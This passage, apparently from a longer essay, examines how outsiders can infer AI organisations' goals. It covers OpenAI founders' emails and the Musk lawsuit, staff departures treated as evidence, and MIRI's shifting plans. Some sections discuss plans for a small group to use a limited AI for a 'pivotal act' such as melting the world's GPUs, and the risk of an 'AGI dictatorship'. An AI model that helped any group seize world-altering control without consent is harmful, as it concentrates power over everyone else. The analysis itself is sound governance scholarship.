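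Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. A limit on perplexity would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward that can make a model more capable without improving its perplexity. A company could then stay within the limit while its systems became more dangerous.

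As evidence of OpenAI's goals, the proposal has the same weakness as Amodei's calls, because it binds nobody until others agree. OpenAI would give stronger evidence if it named its first limit now and held back a model that exceeded it. It would also have to explain who decides whether its safeguards are adequate, since a limit it could lift on its own judgement would barely restrain it.

Even a sincere commitment to human control leaves open which humans would have control. A superintelligent system would be under human control whether it obeyed a few executives at one company or an elected government, but these arrangements would distribute power very differently. An observer who wants to know what OpenAI would do with such a system needs to know which arrangement its leaders have in mind.

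## OpenAI's private records set against its public statements

In September 2017, OpenAI's founders argued by email about who should control a very powerful AI. One of them, Elon Musk, sued the company in 2024. The case made public many of the founders' emails and parts of the journal of another founder, Greg Brockman.

People who infer an organisation's goals from its public conduct rarely find out whether they were right. In OpenAI's early years, outsiders had little more than its launch announcement, its charter and some blog posts. They can now compare these with the founders' emails to one another from that time. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects the emails in date order, some from court documents and others from posts that OpenAI published in its own defence.

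### From nonprofit to public benefit corporation

Musk, Brockman, Sam Altman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015. According to a January 2026 court order, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, they had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). Musk gave about $38 million and left the board in February 2018. That April, OpenAI promised in a public charter to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all.

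In March 2019, OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary that capped the returns of investors and employees. OpenAI moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019, another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023.

The nonprofit's board still had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft offered jobs to him and his colleagues. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Sutskever, one of the three, left the company in May 2024, and many of its safety researchers left that year.

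OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, in which Microsoft received a 27% stake, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026). The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not investors' returns. These formal powers are substantial, but nearly the same people sat on both boards when the arrangement began.

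### Openness

In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents with the world. Its founding certificate said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit", but only "when applicable". Many outsiders took the company's name as a commitment to share its research.

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, Musk forwarded the other founders an email criticising this policy. It linked to a blog post about what might happen if AI improved very suddenly and safe systems were harder to build than unsafe ones. In that case, publishing everything would help any careless group that had enough computers build an unsafe one.

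Sutskever replied that it would make sense "to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. He added in brackets that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup".

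In *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) quoted this email to show that Musk had never expected the company to release everything. The quotation in the post's main text stops just before the words about recruitment. Those words matter for judging the original promise because they describe openness as a way to hire people.

Other emails show how much the founders worried about hiring. Musk told Altman in December 2015 that the "whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent. In February 2016, Brockman reported that new employees were getting a salary of $175,000 and a bonus of $125,000, while Facebook had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year. OpenAI couldn't match its rivals' pay, so it had a strong reason to offer researchers the freedom to publish.

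The founders had other considerations besides recruitment. Sutskever's reason for sharing less later was safety, and Altman had written six months before the launch that they would keep discussing what to open-source. They also did not hide their doubts completely. In March 2016, Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at *Wired*, saying that giving away research was best in the short term but might not be later. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said publicly that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

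The founders had planned from the beginning to become less open, although their early announcements gave little sign of it. An outsider who saw OpenAI's later secrecy as proof that its goals had changed would therefore have been at least partly wrong. However, Sutskever's email anticipated secrecy only for safety, so the early plan can't explain the commercial reasons that came later. Under the 2019 agreement, Microsoft had the exclusive right to commercialise one of OpenAI's models for a year, during which OpenAI could not make it open source. When OpenAI withheld the technical details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited competition as well as safety.

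### Nonprofit status

A draft of the launch announcement described OpenAI as a nonprofit "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". Musk had already told Altman in November 2015 that it would probably be better to have an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit.

By mid-2017, the founders had learned that their research needed far more computing power than they had expected. They spent the summer negotiating over a for-profit company.

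| Date in 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 July | Sutskever estimates that AGI will need up to $10 billion of hardware |
| 21 July | Brockman proposes a for-profit company from 2018, and Musk says he has a plan to discuss |
| 4 September | Musk reportedly insists on 50–60% of the shares |
| 15 September | Musk's wealth manager registers a public benefit corporation for OpenAI |
| 20 September | Sutskever and Brockman object to Musk's terms, and Musk ends the talks |
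| 21–22 September | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever say that they want to continue with the nonprofit |
| 6 November | Brockman writes in his journal that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp" |

When Musk ended the talks, he said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied the next morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" He had a financial reason to say so, since another donor also had strong views. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* notes that Holden Karnofsky, whose foundation had granted OpenAI $30 million, reportedly disliked the move to a for-profit. According to Altman, Karnofsky might have given more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit.

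Brockman was less enthusiastic in his journal. In September 2017, he called the dispute the only chance to "get out from Elon" and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November, he wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He added that Musk could correctly say they "weren't honest with him in the end", because they still hoped to set up a for-profit without him. A few days later, he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

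OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accused Musk of cherry-picking from the journal and published longer extracts. Musk had asked Brockman and Sutskever to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and agreeing not to quit for some time. The remark about a lie comes from Brockman's notes on how to answer him. In the next lines, Brockman suggests telling Musk that they had concerns and wanted to see how much money they could raise. OpenAI said that Brockman and Sutskever never accepted Musk's terms and so never made the promise that would have been a lie. In the same entry, Brockman ranks a well-funded nonprofit second, after a b-corp with suitable controls and ahead of quitting.

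OpenAI also found a misleading quotation in Musk's filing, which said he had insisted that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". According to the notes of the call quoted there, Musk was asking how to turn the nonprofit into something essentially philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp or something". He wanted the nonprofit to survive in some form, but he did not object to a for-profit.

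This context makes the remark about a lie look much better, though it helps less with the remark about honesty. OpenAI said in 2026 that the founders' preference for a b-corp "was not a secret", but Brockman had written at the time that Musk could correctly say they weren't honest about it. His private note is better evidence than a post OpenAI published while preparing for trial. Still, he may have been predicting how a future conversion would look, since he had just written about the "very nasty fight" it would cause.

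In a January 2018 email, Brockman told Musk that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit because the moral high ground was their "biggest tool". He also reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". In March, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wondered whether the big donors knew about them. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open project so that others could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

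Musk did know something about it, because Shivon Zilis, who worked for him and advised OpenAI, told him that month that Altman was considering investments with returns capped at 50 times the original stake. OpenAI told the public much less in the charter it published in April, saying only that it expected "to marshal substantial resources".

The draft announcement of the for-profit subsidiary in March 2019 gave two reasons for the new structure. OpenAI had been unable to raise enough money as a nonprofit, and its leaders had feared that becoming an ordinary for-profit would mean giving up the mission. The private records support the first reason. Sutskever had been warning about hardware costs since 2017, and Musk wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately". The second is incomplete. The founders were willing to set up a for-profit in 2017, but the talks failed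 because they couldn't agree on who would control it.

An outsider who attributed the 2019 change to a new constraint would therefore have been largely right. But they would not have known that OpenAI's leaders had wanted a for-profit for more than a year, or that at least one of those leaders was also thinking about his own wealth.

Altman also described investors' potential returns as more modest than the subsidiary's terms allowed. He told Musk that investors knew "they should never expect a profit", but the attached draft allowed the first investors to receive up to 100 times their money. According to testimony quoted in the court order, investors could receive more than $250 billion in total before the nonprofit got any of the remaining returns.

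### Who would control a very powerful AI

OpenAI's charter promised to avoid uses of AI that would "unduly concentrate power". The founders had privately discussed the same danger, and their emails about it are often closer to their public position than their emails on other subjects.

In August 2017, Zilis reported that Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable condition was that nobody should have absolute control of AGI. Musk offered a partial solution on 13 September. He would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but the board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people, leaving him with about a quarter of the influence.

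A week later, in an email headed "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that this was not enough, because the proposed structure gave him a path to absolute control over AGI. He had said that he didn't want such control, but the negotiation had shown them how important control was to him. They thought he might choose to keep it as the company made progress, whatever he intended at the time. OpenAI's goal, they wrote, was "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship", so it would be a bad idea to let anyone become a dictator if they chose to.

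Brockman and Sutskever asked what the structure would let Musk do if he changed his mind, rather than trying to settle what he wanted. Their reasoning was much like that of an outsider who worries that good conduct before gaining power proves little about conduct afterwards.

The email is fairly strong evidence that Brockman and Sutskever meant what they wrote, because it put their relationship with their largest donor at risk. Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. But they also had selfish reasons to refuse his terms. Brockman wrote in his journal that accepting them would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". In the email, he and Sutskever admitted that the prospect of financial returns had been driving their decisions, and that they had been ready to ignore the question of long-term control until Altman stood his ground.

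They also had doubts about Altman. They told him they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, since his stated reasons had changed, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

The founders objected to control by one person more firmly than to control by a small group. In June 2015, Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. When it was unclear how to do that, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied "Agree on all". Six months later, Altman wrote in his draft of the launch announcement that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few", without mentioning the five-person proposal.

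The nonprofit had less control in practice than its legal powers implied. Musk had argued in 2017 that the others' ability to leave was their greatest power. Sutskever and Brockman disagreed, arguing that a company on the way to AGI would matter more than any individual. In November 2023, employees' threat to leave overcame the board, but it restored the chief executive's power instead of limiting it.

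OpenAI's leaders had also considered ending the nonprofit's control. The court order quotes a plan that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022. One of the plan's objectives was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", the legal risk that a charity improperly enriches private individuals. In December 2024, OpenAI publicly proposed that a public benefit corporation should run and control the business. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

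OpenAI's earlier plans suggest that outside pressure was a large part of why the nonprofit kept its power. Someone who saw only the final structure might instead credit OpenAI's leaders with choosing to preserve that power. If outside pressure did matter this much, the nonprofit's control depends partly on regulators' continuing interest in it.

### Staff departures as a costly signal

There are fewer private records from 2023 and 2024, but outsiders could see who left OpenAI and what they gave up. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of what the company had secured by mid-2023.

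Leike's criticism was specific, but he did not give up much by leaving, because he joined Anthropic within weeks. Sutskever left at about the same time, said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI, and founded his own company. A resignation by someone with good alternatives is weak evidence about the employer, particularly if the person won't say why they left.

Daniel Kokotajlo's departure in April 2024 was a much costlier signal. He said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and they could lose the shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. He kept his shares because OpenAI said, after the terms became public, that it would not take them away from former employees, but the strength of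 the signal depends on the loss he expected when he refused.

The agreement also makes other people's silence hard to interpret. An employee who left quietly before OpenAI changed its policy might have had no complaints, or might not have been able to afford to voice them.

Even a very costly departure can be weaker evidence than it looks, because journalists report on whoever makes the sacrifice. Suppose a company has 50 safety researchers. Each has a 2% chance of giving up most of their wealth to be free to criticise the company if it takes safety seriously, and an 8% chance if it doesn't. An observer starts out 60% confident that the company takes safety seriously.

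| What the observer learns | Probability if the company takes safety seriously | Probability if it doesn't | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher, chosen in advance, did this | 2% | 8% | 27% |
| At least one of the 50 did this | 64% | 98% | 49% |
| At least five of the 50 did this | 0.3% | 37% | 1% |

The last row holds only if the researchers decide independently. Colleagues talk to each other, and several may leave because they trust the same person, so five departures would be weaker evidence than the table implies. Still, the number of people who give up something substantial to leave is more informative than the fame of any one of them. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on long-term safety had left, but few of them had risked as much as he had.

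The employees who threatened to leave in November 2023 risked much less. Microsoft had offered them jobs, and many expected to sell shares soon at a price that depended on the company's survival. Their letter showed that they wanted Altman back, but not whether they trusted his judgement on safety or wanted to protect their money. Some colleagues who knew him well had mixed views. According to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, the former chief technology officer Mira Murati testified in 2026 that Altman had sowed distrust among executives, but that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive.

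### What the courts decided

Musk claimed that his donations had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI broke it by becoming a closed, profit-making business. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she called the emails "highly suggestive" but thought it was a toss-up whether a trust had ever existed.

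OpenAI (2025) then asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, arguing that Musk had no right to sue over the alleged trust and that there was no trust to enforce. The judge refused on 15 January 2026, ruling that Musk, as a donor, had the right to sue. She also found genuine disputes about whether he had attached conditions to his gifts, whether he had relied on the founders' assurances, and when he discovered the alleged fraud.

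The judge wrote in her order that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest" an intention to deceive, but she did not decide whether anyone had lied. At this stage, she had to read the evidence in the way most favourable to Musk, who was resisting the motion.

The jury never considered the fraud claim, the one that depended most directly on the journal. Fortune (2026) reports that shortly before the trial, the judge granted Musk's request to reduce his case from 26 claims to two. These were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense).

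Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that, after a three-week trial, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims on 18 May 2026 (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The Decoder (2026) notes that the jury answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. The court therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise to its donors.

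William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called the result a substantive decision and said the jury had found that Musk's stories were not facts. Musk called it a technicality. Musk's description is closer to what the jurors decided, but their finding modestly supports OpenAI's claim that it hadn't hidden its move to a for-profit structure from him. The charitable trust claim had a three-year limit and Musk sued in August 2024, so the jury must have thought that he knew or should have known enough to sue by August 2021. The finding has little bearing on whether the founders were honest with him in 2017.

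The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Winning the appeal would not by itself establish that OpenAI had betrayed its mission, because an appeals court that disagreed about the time limit could send the case back for someone else to decide the remaining questions.

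### Limits of the private records

Both sides published the records to win a lawsuit. Musk's lawyers chose the journal's most damaging lines, and OpenAI chose the emails in which Musk wanted control. A lawyer who can search years of someone's private notes will probably find an embarrassing sentence whether or not the person was sincere. When the judge quoted the journal in January 2026, the rest of it was still under seal, as ChatGPT Is Eating the World pointed out, so outsiders couldn't check how typical the quoted lines were.

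The published versions also contain errors. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) gives the same time for Musk's angry reply and Altman's message of enthusiasm for the nonprofit. The court's copy, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, shows that Altman waited until the next morning, which makes his message look more like a considered answer. The judge's order describes Zilis as a board member in 2017, but in a March 2018 email she was still discussing whether to join.

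People who expect others to read their emails may keep the most sensitive subjects out of them. In December 2018, Altman offered to talk to Musk about fundraising and hardware but said he "would prefer not to put either of those in email". The lack of an incriminating email about either subject is therefore only weak evidence that nothing incriminating happened.

Brockman's journal is useful evidence because he wasn't trying to persuade anyone, but people also use journals to try out thoughts they later reject. The same day he wrote that he wanted Musk out, he also wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and "pretty morally bankrupt" to convert it without him. A reader who treats either remark as his settled intention has to explain why he also wrote the other.

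Even a complete journal from Brockman would describe only one member of the coalition. According to his notes of 6 November, Sutskever leaned towards a b-corp but could be happy with a nonprofit, while Altman had only weak views and mainly wanted Brockman and Sutskever to be motivated. Musk wanted control and, soon afterwards, to merge OpenAI into Tesla. The emails record a bargain among these four, and only Altman and Brockman were still at OpenAI when it restructured in 2025.

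## Four plans at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

OpenAI changed its plans while it was taking on investors and losing most of its founders, so it is hard to tell how much each of these affected the plans. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI, has changed its plans at least as drastically without doing either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded it with two others in 2000, has stayed. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a collection of MIRI's tax filings, lists him as a director or chair in every year from 2014 to 2024. The filings also show that MIRI has funded itself mainly from donations and, more recently, from savings built up from them.

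The comparison isn't perfect, because MIRI has had five leaders since 2004, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The latest took over in 2023, the year MIRI last changed its plan. Still, neither a new owner nor the founder's departure can explain the changes of plan.

| Plan | Approximate dates | Belief behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible | 2000–2003 | A more intelligent AI would also be more moral |
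| Build an AI with humane values that would reshape the world | 2003–2016 | An AI will have good values only if its designers learn how to give it them |
| Get a limited AI built for one decisive protective act | 2016–2020 | AI may arrive before anyone can solve the whole problem |
| Seek an international ban on smarter-than-human AI | Since 2023 | Research will not succeed in time, but governments may listen |

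### From speed to humane values

MIRI was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In a 2001 announcement, republished in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky wrote that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the first AI to surpass humans. MIRI later explained that its founders had wanted to do this as fast as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky eventually decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of making such an AI safe.

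Documents from the time make the break look less sharp. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, published in June 2001, already discussed how to design a benevolent AI and whether one might turn out to be hostile. The tax filings show no break. Timelines Wiki reports that from 2000 to 2006 they gave the mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", which fitted both plans. The wording changed in 2007 and again in 2010, though the plan stayed much the same. An outsider who tracked only the official mission would have missed the real change of plan and might have wrongly inferred two others.

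In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed an AI that would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly, and then act on it. People in and around MIRI later called this kind of AI a "sovereign", because it would use its own judgement to shape the whole world.

For some years, MIRI put much of its effort into finding supporters. Its 2011 strategic plan, written when it was called the Singularity Institute, combined research with recruitment through an online forum and an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which was starting to make a profit. MIRI sold the conference in December 2012 and concentrated on mathematical research. Its programme income fell from about $295,000 in 2012 to about $1,200 in 2013, according to ProPublica.

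### Who would build the AI

In early 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, rewrote MIRI's mission. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), which Muehlhauser wrote, says the two men disagreed. Yudkowsky usually talked about MIRI, or a "functional equivalent", building the AI. Muehlhauser hoped this wouldn't be necessary, and noted that few people thought a nonprofit had much chance of building it first.

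They compromised on a statement that MIRI existed to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact. MIRI would do research, raise awareness, advise leaders and, "as necessary", build such an intelligence itself. The words "as necessary" made the statement acceptable to both men. Cyert and March would have seen this as a coalition agreeing on its official goal while leaving its operative goal open.

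That October, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser discussed strategy with three outsiders: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist and later a co-founder of Anthropic. MIRI (2014) says it edited and paraphrased the transcript, partly for privacy, so the exact wording is uncertain.

In the edited version, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilisation wasn't handling the problem and summed up the mission as "just go do it". He had little hope that a set of safety results could rescue a careless project at the last minute. But he said the AI could come from outside "MIRI's basement", from any project that had been far more worried about safety from the start than existing ones were.

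Karnofsky asked whether MIRI should think mainly about its own AI or about research others could use. Muehlhauser's reasons for doing technical research would have applied either way. He thought such research attracted exceptionally able people, impressed academics and might reveal how hard the problem was. Building its own AI was therefore a serious possibility for MIRI in 2013, but its two leaders gave it different weight.

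### A limited AI and private research

In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), senior staff reported that they now expected AGI sooner than before. That December, the *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) worked backwards from a good outcome to describe how the world might survive the arrival of AGI.

MIRI thought humanity would need a stable period in which to decide what it wanted, because anyone who hurried to settle the long-term future would probably make catastrophic mistakes. To reach that period, someone would first have to remove the immediate danger from AI. MIRI thought the most likely way to do this was a "minimal aligned AGI", a safe system with just enough ability to carry out a few scientific and engineering tasks. Its developers would need trustworthy leaders, tight security, closed research and a lead over their rivals, and MIRI knew of no project that met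 all its conditions. MIRI saw its own work as the earliest step in this plan. It would find out which kinds of AI would be easiest to understand and make safe, and it intended to share what it learned with leading developers.

At least two readers took the list for MIRI's own plan. Rob Bensinger's *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* corrected them on MIRI's behalf, saying that MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI". Another reader replied that MIRI did not seem to have explained why it no longer wanted to build a sovereign straight away. The 2017 update does explain why a limited AI would be safer, but not what MIRI had learned since 2013 to change its mind. Shorter timelines are a plausible reason. However, the staff revised their timelines some time after August 2016, and one person who knows MIRI's history puts the switch at around 2016, so MIRI may have changed its plan before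 it revised its timelines.

MIRI's revenue rose from $2.4 million in 2016 to $5.9 million in 2017, and its *2017 in review* (2018) credited the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency donors. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018) announced that MIRI would now keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. He acknowledged that MIRI could do this partly because it was less short of funds, so the change came from having more money as well as from a new belief.

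Soares, then the executive director, gave several reasons for the secrecy. Insights into safe AI might also help people build dangerous AI, and researchers had reported thinking more freely when they knew nobody outside would hear their ideas. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders also took time. He expected the policy to lose the institute some recruits, reduce scientific feedback and leave donors unable to judge the work.

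The secrecy makes it difficult to know what MIRI was trying to build. Soares disclosed that the staff were writing software and looking for a replacement for the usual way of training AI, one that would produce systems people could understand. He described the software as a way to test ideas, and said the new methods would not be sorting pictures of cats any time soon. But an outsider couldn't rule out that the software and methods were early parts of a system MIRI hoped to use. MIRI would have had reason to keep the work private in either case, so the secrecy is only weak evidence of its purpose. It is slightly suspicious that MIRI adopted closed research within a year of publishing it as one of its conditions for a project fit to build AGI.

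MIRI's small budget seems to be evidence against this, but people there may not have regarded it as an obstacle. MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, far less than a leading AI company. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalled in *What about the “Task AGI” and “pivotal act” stuff?* that people there expected a big jump in capability. They thought a deliberately limited system could be very inefficient and still be far ahead of its competitors. If so, their intentions depended on what they thought they could build.

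### The turn to politics

In 2018, Soares wrote that when MIRI talked about research, it "really genuinely" did not mean outreach. By December 2020, MIRI's leaders had concluded that the research they began in 2017 had largely failed, and they were looking for another plan. In 2023, they decided to ask governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. They would continue research but thought it would probably matter less than policy and public communication.

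MIRI explained the reversal in its 2024 strategy update. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the technical problem in time, and OpenAI's new models had impressed some MIRI staff more than they expected. It had also been surprised by how reasonably the public and politicians responded to warnings about extinction. According to a note in the same document, one staff member disagreed and thought research was still MIRI's main strength.

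A shortage of money can't explain this change. Donors gave MIRI $25.8 million in 2021, and it ended that year with net assets worth more than four years of spending. Donations then fell to $0.6 million in 2024. The drop shows little about what donors thought of the new plan, because *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* (2024) indicates that MIRI had not held a formal fundraiser since 2019.

The ban remains MIRI's plan. A March 2026 copy of its research page, kept by Longterm Wiki, describes its current focus as trying to halt the development of increasingly general AI. But MIRI does not want the halt to last forever. In its 2024 update, it said it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares hoped that people with enhanced minds would eventually work out how to build it safely.

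### What MIRI would have done with a powerful AI

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai (2025) argued that MIRI's plan of around 2013 was bad even given what people knew then. Dai had been urging Yudkowsky's group since 2004 to consider enhancing human intelligence and warning people about unsafe AI instead.

Dai's main argument is that the plan was either pointless or reckless, because a small team working quickly and in secret could never be sure it had found every hidden flaw in its AI. If its members were careful enough to recognise this, they would never switch the AI on. Switching it on anyway would have been reckless. Dai added that the AI would have relied on Yudkowsky's own disputed philosophy, that a few people would have held world-altering power at some point, and that most of the world would have refused permission. The plan also encouraged others to join the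 race. For example, a co-founder of DeepMind first heard about AGI in a talk by Yudkowsky.

Steven Byrnes, who said he was partly playing devil's advocate, replied that the talk came from a separate decision to publicise the subject, since MIRI could have tried to build an AI quietly or given talks without building anything. He also thought Dai was comparing the plan with an ideal. He argued that someone was going to build a superintelligence, and that a large international project would probably have the same hidden flaws and concentration of power. He doubted Dai's alternative too, because the geniuses already alive had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI.

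Byrnes's reply is a reasonable defence of MIRI's motives, but it doesn't settle whether MIRI would have switched the AI on, and MIRI never came close enough to a working system for anyone to find out. Dai thinks Yudkowsky would have, because Yudkowsky had claimed to have solved metaethics (the question of what moral claims mean) and was willing to tackle the remaining philosophical problems alone. Dai asked how anyone would catch the mistakes of a team's only philosopher. Another participant read the same old exchange and agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident about finding the answers, but saw no sign that he would have believed he had them when he didn't.

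For the later plan, people at MIRI discussed what a limited AI might do. Taylor once suggested using one to earn billions of dollars, and colleagues told her that the act had to be much bigger. Another idea was to melt all the world's graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. Dai objected that people would make more chips and the race would resume. According to Dai, Yudkowsky had a different task in mind and kept it secret. MIRI was therefore fairly open about the kind of power it thought someone should use, but outsiders couldn't assess the use its founder preferred.

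Oliver Habryka, who had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, disputed that MIRI planned to do any of this itself. In his experience, it was trying to solve the technical problem, build a research field and improve the judgement of powerful decision-makers. He saw an enormous difference between trying to take over the world and advising whoever builds a very powerful AI, ideally someone with legitimacy, to use it to end the danger. After talking to Habryka and Taylor, Dai edited a description of MIRI's plan, replacing an AI that would "take over the world" with a "world-altering" AI.

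Habryka's account fits Bensinger's correction and the 2017 update. It is weakest for the years of confidential research. He said he understood those years much less well, and they might have included an attempt to build a safe AI. After rereading old discussions, he also became more convinced that building one had been a real option earlier. Dai suggested that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was both the most eager to build an AI and the most influential. The 2013 compromise supports Dai's suggestion for its period, but no comparable document exists for 2018 to 2020.

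MIRI says it always wanted the long-term future to go well and changed its methods as it learned. That aim is broad enough to fit almost any plan, including all four of MIRI's, so its conduct is better evidence of its goals. MIRI gave up a profitable conference, accepted the drawbacks of secrecy and told its donors that its main research programme had failed. An organisation concerned mainly with its own survival would have been reluctant to do these things. However, each new belief after the first made MIRI's warnings seem more urgent, and none implied that the world needed MIRI less. MIRI concluded that AI was dangerous by default, then that it was coming sooner, and then that research would not be enough.

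The ban is weak evidence of whether MIRI would once have used such power. By 2023, MIRI had no prospect of building a powerful AI, so it had almost nothing to lose from a ban, which would also stop developers it considered reckless. Its earlier statements are better evidence because it made them when its leaders thought that they, or a similar group, might build one. Together they suggest that MIRI long approved of a careful group changing the world without first asking everyone else. MIRI's own role shrank from builder in 2001 to possible builder in 2013 and, at least officially, to adviser in 2017.

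### What an outsider could have predicted in 2013

The 2013 mission included raising awareness and advising leaders, so it covered everything MIRI was doing in 2024. But it would not have helped anyone predict that those two activities would become the priority. In 2013 MIRI had just sold its conference, and Yudkowsky was saying that civilisation wasn't going to handle the problem, so an outsider would reasonably have expected more mathematics and less politics.

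Some people foresaw parts of what happened. In a conversation published by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Amodei suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might discover something that changed everyone's view of intelligent systems, and wondered whether MIRI's work would still be relevant. Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype who supported MIRI, thought this unlikely from any such company except Google. Amodei was closer to the truth, but he was predicting AI progress rather than MIRI's response to it. Habryka more directly credited the researcher Carl Shulman, who had made a prediction about 14 years earlier that Habryka thought had held up well. MIRI had tried its secret research, realised that it wouldn't work and changed course.

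Even someone who understood MIRI's aims perfectly would have struggled to predict its campaign for a ban. Suppose that in 2013 this person gave a 70% chance that MIRI's research would fail by 2024, a 30% chance that politicians would be taking the risk of extinction from AI seriously by then, and a 60% chance that MIRI would campaign for a ban if both happened. If the first two events were independent, the chance of a campaign by this route was about 13%. Most of the uncertainty was about whether the first two events would happen, so the low figure would not have meant that this person had misjudged MIRI.

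A prospective donor now faces the same difficulty. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a representative said MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had tried before, so its past projects were of little help in judging the next ones. The main exception was its recent book for the general public, which was also new to MIRI and gave outsiders some evidence of how well it could change direction.

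## Technology organisations after a change of owner or leader

MIRI changed its plans without changing owners or losing its founder. When an organisation gets a new owner or leader, observers tend to blame the newcomer for whatever happens next. Three technology organisations allow a rough comparison, because each had publicly refused a potentially profitable kind of business. WhatsApp and DeepMind both got new owners. WhatsApp then lost its founders, while DeepMind's best-known founder stayed in charge for another 12 years. Wikipedia has belonged to the same nonprofit since 2003, under several chief executives.

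### WhatsApp and advertising

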